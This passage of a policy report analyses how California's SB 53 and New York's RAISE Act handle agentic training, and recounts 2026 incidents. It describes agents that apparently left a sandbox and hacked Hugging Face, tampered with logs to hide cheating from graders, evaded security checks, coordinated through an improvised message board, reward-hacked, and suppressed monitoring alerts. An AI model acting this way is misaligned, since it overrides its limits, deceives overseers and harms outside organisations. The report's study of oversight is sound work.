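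They also question whether quarterly reports suit models that change constantly. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything between reports. Agentic training could produce this kind of gradual change, because each batch of tasks could improve the agent a little.

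Despite these serious weaknesses, the summaries could help establish responsibility after an accident, though they would do less to prevent one. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public documents, so it should apply to the summaries too. If an agent later caused serious harm, investigators could compare what the company had told Cal OES with what its engineers knew at the time.

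Outside evaluators could find problems that a company doesn't know about and so can't include in its summary. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how developers and outside evaluators could organise such work, using risks from internal AI use as its example. It recommends redacting sensitive information from the resulting reports, but not findings that would merely embarrass the developer. Whether these evaluators learned anything about training would depend on the scope they agreed with the company.

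The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, presents SB 53 as an example of that approach. For internal-use summaries, though, the law relies on trust and provides little verification. The report's list of what California still needs includes stronger capacity for evaluating AI, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Such research could take place entirely inside a company. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the rules: Michael Chen to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI.

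## New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 to January 2027

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The bill was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, and parts of it might have produced evidence about agentic training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten Act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, copies most of California's law but adds registration and an office that can make rules. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and as of December 2026 it had not compelled any company to disclose anything.

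### The bill of June 2025

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) described its subject as "the training and use" of frontier models but did not require developers to explain how they trained them. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models, whatever their revenue. It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. That would have closed a gap in SB 53, which does not clearly cover a small agent trained to imitate a large one.

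The bill required a developer to adopt a written safety protocol, publish it with redactions, and put safeguards in place before deploying a model. Its definition of "deploy" included using the model, so a company would have needed a protocol before its employees began working with a new coding agent. The definition excluded "training or developing the frontier model", so an agent being trained in a simulated office would not have counted as deployed. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether such an agent is in internal use.

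The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The developer had to test whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control, and whether someone could use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. For the first test, a developer might put an agent on a sealed-off computer and see whether it found a way out. For the second, the developer might give the agent a small model, some computing power and a week to improve the model.

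The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. For the test on the sealed-off computer, the records would probably include the agent's tools, its time limit and the rule for scoring an escape. SB 53 requires only a summary. But even a complete record would not describe the model's training, unless the developer mentioned that it had trained the agent on similar tasks. Officials could ask to see the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required, but had no similar right to the test records.

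The rules on incidents would probably have revealed the most about training. A developer had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", which could be a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of technical controls. The incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. If an agent got past the network restrictions of its training environment and probed outside computers in a way that showed real skill at breaking in, the developer would probably have had to report it. An agent that edited its own score would be a harder case, because such cheating seldom suggests a danger to 100 people. A company might also have argued that the duty applied only to deployed models, although the section's heading referred to "frontier model training and use".

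The bill as passed did not require audits. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law-firm summary, lists a yearly independent audit among the bill's requirements, possibly because it drew on an earlier draft. The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, referred to audit reports and had a section on employees' rights, but lawmakers removed both before passage.

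### What the amendment replaced

Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was reasonable, since the bill relied on words such as "unreasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them. The amendment solved this mostly by removing the duties rather than making them more specific.

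The amendment was Senate Bill 8828, with Assembly Bill 9449 as its counterpart. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk (2026). The New York State Senate's text of S8828 repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one.

| Subject | Bill of June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Counts as deployment, so the protocol and safeguards must come first | The framework must cover it, and the state receives confidential summaries |
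| Tests | The developer keeps records that outsiders could use to repeat them | The developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
| Incidents without death or injury | Reportable if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly not reportable, except for some deception of the developer |
| Misleading omissions | Prohibited in required documents, if made knowingly | Not mentioned; false or misleading statements are prohibited |
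| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk | No such ban |
| Official access to redacted text | On request, for the safety protocol | No general right |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The narrower definition of an incident matters most for agentic training. Under the amended Act, a developer whose agent broke out of its training environment would not have to report the escape if the agent injured nobody, caused no catastrophic damage and deceived nobody.

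The removal of the word "omissions" could also matter. If a company had trained a model to break into networks and knowingly left this out of its protocol, the June bill would have let the Attorney General sue if the omission was materially misleading. Under the amended Act, she would have to show that something the company did write was false or misleading.

The amendment also broadened the law. It lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to more than 50, added evading human control to the dangers the law covers, and extended basic duties to frontier developers of any size. It also introduced the words "reinforcement learning", though only in the rule for counting computing power, as in California. But it reduced the duties of some companies. A new company that had spent $2 billion on computing but earned only $100 million a year would have had every duty under the June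 bill. Now its only duties are to provide a short report on each model, report incidents, and make truthful statements about catastrophic risk.

The original version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the original may have been in force for about a week. No company is known to have filed anything under the original version.

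### How the definitions compare with California's

New York's definition of catastrophic risk repeats California's operative wording, including the number of victims, the amount of damage, the three kinds of dangerous conduct, and the exclusions. The third kind of conduct is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives a different version of the definition of catastrophic risk, in which evading control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". S8828 does not have that qualifier in this definition, and adding it would make the definition circular. The qualifier belongs to the definition of a critical safety incident, which is also the same as California's. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, and the qualifier limits the fourth,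 which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

So a developer assessing its models has to consider any foreseeable and material risk that an agent's escape from control would contribute to a catastrophe, even if no escape has yet shown an increased risk. It has to report an actual escape only if the episode fits one of the four categories. These definitions give New York no better chance than California of learning about an incident in training.

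The instructions for safety frameworks do differ. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten. A company could tell California that it considers loss of control when it reviews a model. New York could reasonably expect to read which tests the company runs, when it runs them, and what it does if a model fails. Training is not one of the ten subjects, but the extra detail might reveal something about agentic training if the tests take place during it.

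### Reports within 72 hours

When Hochul signed the original bill, she said it would create a "unified benchmark" with California, while Assemblymember Alex Bores said it "moves beyond California's SB53 in significant ways" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). One of the clearest differences is the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

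Suppose engineers notice on a Monday that an agent in training has been falsifying its command log. By noon on Tuesday they have good reason to believe that it did this to get around their monitoring, and that the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company must then send New York a report by noon on Friday, containing the same four items that California requires.

The shorter deadline does not make more incidents reportable. It could make the first report less informative, because the company may not yet know whether the agent's rewards had encouraged it to falsify the log. The company can file an amended report later but doesn't have to. The state benefits because officials can start asking questions while the engineers are still investigating.

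### Registration, fees and penalties

A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. California has no such requirement. New York will also publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The statement must give the company's names, addresses, contact people and main owners. A private company lists everyone who owns at least 5%, and a publicly traded company lists owners of 50% or more. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. None of the required information concerns training, so starting a large round of agentic training would not require a new filing.

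The Act also lets the office in charge require further information in the statement. That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT might cite this clause to ask a company whether it trains agents by reinforcement learning. But the items the Act lists all concern the company's identity, so the company could argue that any further information must be of the same kind.

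The department will charge each registered company a proportionate share of its costs. The state budget includes $10.4 million for implementing the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If eight companies split that amount equally, each would pay $1.3 million, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whereas California's maximum is always $1 million. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers and cover the same violations. The higher penalty may discourage a company from breaking a promise about training in its framework, but it doesn't require the company to make one. DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing.

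### Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk

New York copied California's requirement that developers send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act does not define internal use either, or list what a summary must contain. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. The article does not mention any instruction to describe training.

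In the earlier example, a company withdrew its internal agent on 16 April. If the same events took place in 2027, the first-quarter summary would be due in New York on 30 April, so DIGIT might first hear of the agent two weeks after the company had stopped using it.

New York has more control than California over the schedule for the summaries and who receives them. A company that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform Cal OES. DIGIT may also pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. So if a New York summary described an agent's behaviour in training, it could reach the Attorney General, who can sue over false statements. California's law doesn't expressly permit such sharing of its summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*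 (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The public will not see the summaries, which the Act exempts from public-records requests. The exemption cites the wrong section of the Act, though, so someone seeking the summaries might argue that it doesn't apply. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. The report could include the number of companies that sent summaries, or a general observation about risks in training, provided it revealed no trade secrets.

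### Whether DIGIT could require details of training

Section 1429 of the Act authorises DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the law, a power that Cal OES lacks. It also provides that DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. The section's non-exhaustive examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to DIGIT.

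DIGIT is not known to have proposed any rule about training. The table shows what it might try.

| Possible rule | What the rule could reveal | DIGIT's likely authority |
|---|---|---|
| After an incident, the company says whether it arose in training, in what environment and with what rewards | Direct evidence of agentic training, but only where something went wrong | Strong, because the Act mentions post-incident information |
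| "Internal use" includes training runs | Confidential summaries of any risk assessments made during training | Fair, because the Act leaves the term undefined |
| Transparency reports state whether the developer used agentic reinforcement learning | Grade 1 evidence for each new frontier model | Uncertain |
| Companies publish full training recipes | Nearly everything an outsider might want to know | Weak |

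The most useful addition for the public would be a rule requiring a simple statement about agentic training. The Act's findings support such a rule, stating that government and the public need "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and that safety depends partly on care in developing models. An office that believes agents trained to complete long tasks pose particular risks could argue that people need to know which models were trained this way.

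A company challenging the rule could argue that the legislature had already decided what a transparency report must contain, and had replaced a broader bill with California's list. This is a better argument than saying that permission to "consider" requirements is weaker than permission to impose them, which is not very convincing. The previous sentence of section 1429 gives DIGIT the power to adopt rules, and considering new requirements would be pointless if it could never adopt any. DIGIT would have a stronger case if it asked only for facts about training that bear on catastrophic risk and allowed the redactions that the Act permits elsewhere.

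Requiring developers to disclose a full training recipe would be much harder to justify, because the recipe would contain trade secrets and much of it would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### Preparations for January 2027

In September 2026, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was previously general counsel at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that he was DIGIT's first full-time hire and that the department had already assigned staff with expertise in AI and cybersecurity.

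The state opened its registration portal in November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, and that a state spokesperson declined to explain how penalties for failing to register would work. A company could comply early, but its registration statement would not describe its training.

On 10 November, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York. It will test advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, which announced the plan in January, described $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state university. About 80 researchers will take part, using computers from Empire AI, a public-private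 consortium. The interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026).

Morrisett told CBS News, in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, that the centre could work on using formal methods to keep agents from escaping their sandboxes. These methods prove mathematically that software meets a specification. The research could make training environments safer without revealing what any particular company does in its own environments.

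Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not solve the problem of unreleased models. Tests of released agents would produce independent grade 3 evidence, which is more trustworthy than a company's own account of its agents' abilities. The centre's reviews of frameworks could reveal more about training. If a framework did not explain how the company tests models during training, a reviewer could recommend that DIGIT ask. DIGIT might also be able to show the centre confidential reports, since it is allowed to share them with other government bodies, but it is unclear whether a research centre at a state university counts as one.

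Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency on 17 November. It will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still recruiting lawyers ten days later. The unit may have the best chance of learning about agentic training in a particular case. If it suspected that a company had lied about the risk from an agent, it could seek the company's internal records through an investigation or lawsuit, and those records might show what the company had trained the agent to do.

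## Agents that left their test environments, May to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. New York's incident rules were not yet in force, so only California's SB 53 could have required a report to a state, and California's emergency office concluded that it did not require one. OpenAI still published a long account of the breach, which contains more information about agentic training than any document SB 53 is known to have compelled.

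### What a developer must report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Under the statute's text, which AGORA reproduces, an event qualifies if:

1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a frontier model gets out of control and this kills or injures someone;
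4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both duties apply to frontier developers of any size. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.

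The definition does not exclude incidents that happen during training. If an agent injured someone during a training run, the developer would have to report it, provided the model had already passed the computing threshold. The only exception based on setting is in the deception category, which excludes deception during tests meant to provoke it.

### From the first signs to disclosure

The first signs of trouble appeared in training runs two months before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and separate incident timeline.

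| Date in 2026 | What happened | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent needs online files for a spreadsheet task but has no internet access. It tries to get around the restriction and fails. | Training run |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others later find such notes and start exchanging messages. | Training run, for the first note |
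| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service. Around this time an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access. | Not stated |
| 26 June to 5 July | Agents gain administrator control of the shared service, which later stops working. | Cybersecurity evaluation |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face. | Cybersecurity evaluation |

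OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. They rebuilt it with tighter access and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

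The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and searched for them there. Over the next few days, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of its code.

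Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

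In its first announcement, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" unreleased model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The August report attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, which a few OpenAI staff used for internal research. OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

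Cal OES, which receives the reports, found that the breach was not reportable. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the office's Homeland Security Division, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A Cal OES spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside all four categories.

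Two of the categories, theft of weights and loss of control, are easy to rule out because they are reportable only if they cause a death or an injury, and no public account of the breach mentions either. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, which might have been reportable under the July 2025 wording, because that wording also counted property damage.

The incident fits half of the definition of a materialised catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to property. Data can count as property, since the law includes intangible property, but nothing published suggests a loss of that size. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate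 to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The size of the harm is part of what makes a risk catastrophic, so it would be a strained reading to say that the risk "materialised" when the agents escaped and that any harm that followed was reportable, however small.

Deception is the category on which a reasonable official could have gone the other way. It has several elements.

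**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** OpenAI found that models had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluation's grader, and their chains of thought were explicit about this. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers, and says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. The statute refers to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, so a failed attempt could count. It also does not require the target to be a person, and a company's automated grader is arguably part of its controls.

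The case becomes stronger if the agents also deceived security software. Metz and Stone, reporting for Bloomberg, describe an independent review of the breach by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. The review found that agents had tried to avoid automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, and had put less effort into avoiding human detection. Avoiding a check is not always deceptive, though, because an agent can bypass a check without giving it false information.

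California's AI law excludes an evaluation only if it is designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That evaluation, ExploitGym, was a hacking test, and OpenAI says it wanted the models to find and exploit the assigned flaws themselves. OpenAI calls what the agents did instead unintended, so it would be awkward for the company to claim that the test was designed to produce that behavior.

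OpenAI's description of the breach suggests materially increased catastrophic risk. It called the breach the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, and "a critical shift in the security landscape". OpenAI could reply that the danger depended on the test conditions. When it reran such evaluations with the instructions and harness its products use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It could also point out that the deception itself has to demonstrate the risk. Much of the documented lying was about cheating on a test, whereas the hacking was what made the breach frightening.

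On balance, Cal OES's conclusion is defensible but not obvious. Snow stated it 16 days before OpenAI published its findings about deception, and no public record shows that the office reexamined the question after reading the August report. State Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach.

If the breach had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. If that was 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, well after OpenAI told the public. If it was 26 May, when a team noticed agents on the internet, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the break-in. But nothing OpenAI has described from May clearly met the definition of a reportable incident, so the state received no warning under the law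 when one would have been most useful.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

### What OpenAI disclosed about training

Metz and Stone reported that OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be more persistent than many other models and to work more collaboratively with other agents. In its own report, OpenAI confirmed that the model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities" and called it highly persistent, but didn't compare it with other models. OpenAI also referred repeatedly to the "reinforcement learning training runs" behind the model and described agents using tools in them to earn a reward.

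This is grade 1 evidence, and it is much more detailed than the passage on lost user edits in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The report describes specific tasks, what the agents did, and which behaviour the reward strengthened.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version produced the same outputs. The agent reached the hidden copy, read the program, and submitted it as its own work. The grader gave it a positive reward, so the training made such behaviour more likely. This is the same problem as the copied fix for the calendar bug, except that the agent had to break in to get the answer.

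In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and set the post's update time to a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It again received a reward. OpenAI had not meant to set tasks that were impossible by legitimate means, but says faults are hard to avoid in training runs of this size.

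The message board also had a precedent in training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool left notes in shared systems, where other agents found them, and the agents began to cooperate. Training reinforced this behavior too. OpenAI believes that the habit grew out of training with the official tool, and that it probably made agents more likely to think of improvising a message board during the July evaluation. Some of the agents in that evaluation came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed.

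OpenAI then measured how these habits changed during training by going back over the models' chains of thought.

| Behaviour | Trend during training | Likely counterpart in the July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in version histories | Rose over the runs that contributed to the breach | Searching Hugging Face for the test's answers |
| Probing systems outside the task | Rose over one of the runs | Leaving the test environment |
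| Unauthorised messages between agents | Roughly constant overall, but serious cases rose sharply | The message board |

These trends suggest that agentic training helped cause the breach, but they don't prove it, because OpenAI did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without these rewards. The evaluation also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A model trained never to give up will keep looking for other ways in when a problem has no solution, and by OpenAI's account the July agents did so.

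Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, told Mission Local that a federal institute should regulate reinforcement learning, which he called "the exact issue that caused" the incident. His explanation gives too little weight to the impossible tasks and the missed alarms, but politicians rarely propose to regulate the training method itself. Outsiders can discuss that method largely because of OpenAI's report.

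The report still leaves out most of the training recipe, including the number and length of the training tasks, the share of computing that went to reinforcement learning, and the full set of rewards. Its account of training also relies largely on what OpenAI said. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the training runs in May. The reviewers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. OpenAI has some interest in describing the breach as reward hacking, which it calls a long-standing problem for the whole field, and not as a failure of management. But its admission that its own rewards had strengthened the behaviour is more believable because it is unflattering.

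SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to publish any of this. Even if the breach had been reportable, a short confidential report to Cal OES would have been enough. OpenAI says it published the report to share what it had learned with the wider industry, but the choice was not entirely free, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and involved the police. OpenAI's team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and nothing in SB 53 clearly required the company to tell anyone.

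In the report, OpenAI also promises to penalise unsafe behaviour more widely during reinforcement learning, to monitor chains of thought in training runs of its frontier models, and to set thresholds at which it will intervene in a run. Its May SB 53 framework contains no commitments this specific. The law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, but that duty does not cover promises made in an incident report unless OpenAI adds them to the framework.

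### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, within a month of those promises, an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again, this time during training, which cast doubt on one of the promises. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, gives OpenAI's account in detail.

The agent had to use biographical clues to find information about a person who had written a blog post. It had a search tool and a stored copy of the web, but was not supposed to reach the live internet. When the tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried other search engines and failed. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the benchmark. When that did not help, it found a gap in the network controls and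 contacted a public chatbot through it. After a test question about the capital of France got through, the agent sent 18 more messages. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to get further onto the internet.

This is direct evidence of agentic training. OpenAI describes the environment, the tools and the task, and mentions a "reward signal" that already penalised the behaviour. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* also places the episode in reinforcement learning. In August, OpenAI had found that its rewards encouraged agents to break rules, but it says that in September the agent behaved this way even though the reward was right. A penalty makes a behaviour less likely in later attempts but does not stop the attempt in progress, so training also needs working network controls and someone who can end the run.

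The run did not end when it should have. OpenAI's account and the Attorney General's are close on the facts:

| | OpenAI's account | The Attorney General's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A human reviewer acknowledged an alert | OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes |
| Automatic shutdown | Did not work as expected | Did not happen |
| How long the run continued | About two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert | Another two hours before human reviewers intervened |
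| Explanation | The failed shutdown caused confusion about whether anyone should stop the run | Inadequate safeguards |

The allegation comes from California's November lawsuit, as IBTimes UK summarises it, and no court has tested it. The duration is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI's figure is longer than the lawsuit's. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that monitoring flagged the breach after 15 minutes. OpenAI's version is in one respect more troubling, because in it a person had already seen the alert when the two and a half hours began. The main disagreement is over whether this was a technical fault that people handled badly or a sign that OpenAI was running training it could not safely supervise.

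OpenAI's August report said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. If the September alert was severe enough for that rule to apply, the run lasted about five times as long as it should have. OpenAI explained that people were unsure whether to stop the run, which suggests that the new procedure was not yet working. OpenAI afterwards paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

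SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the episode. Nobody was hurt and the damage, if any, was slight. The episode took place in training, so the exclusion for evaluations could not apply, but OpenAI's account does not describe the agent as deceiving anyone when it got past the barrier. Cal OES is not known to have made any finding about the episode. The public learned of it within a week because OpenAI published an account.

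A stronger candidate for the deception category emerged in October. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally, outside any test, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press story *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If the agents hid what they were doing, the remaining question under SB 53 would be whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge.

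### Incidents elsewhere

Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents. No public record shows that a company reported any of them to Cal OES, although a confidential report would not appear in public records. KQED wrote in July that Google DeepMind had not disclosed any similar incident, but noted that one could still have occurred.

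Anthropic's Mythos model made one of the few escapes to which the exclusion for evaluations might apply. In April, KQED reports, a researcher tested an early version by challenging it to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. Under SB 53, the exclusion would matter only if the model had also deceived its developer.

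Some incidents happen outside the developer's own computers. OpenAI has described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while attacking a simulated network. The institute had turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given the agents live internet access, but had not told them explicitly how they were allowed to use it. SB 53's reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, so it could apply to a test that someone else ran, though the developer would have to learn of the incident first. In this case, there was again no reported injury or catastrophe.

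The number of such incidents is uncertain. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had made 27 of those cases public. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not successful attacks. If the figures are right, the state learned of most of the cases through an investigation.

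## What insiders may disclose and what they have disclosed, 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed agents that were on the internet without permission. The company probably had no duty to tell the state, but California's SB 53 might have protected a team member who told it. The law protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers or violations, and these employees often know far more about training than their company publishes. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, although an older New York law covers more people than SB 53 does.

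### Who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for certain disclosures, or to prevent them by policy or contract. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either of two things:

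1. the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk;
2. the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, for instance by failing to report an incident or to follow its own framework.

The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include the press. The law bans agreements that block disclosures to these recipients, or disclosures that California's general whistleblower law already protects. Bloomberg Government's commentary *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* overstates the ban when it says the law prohibits confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

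That general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a breach of SB 53 is a violation of law, so any employee may report one. Only covered employees may report a danger that breaks no law.

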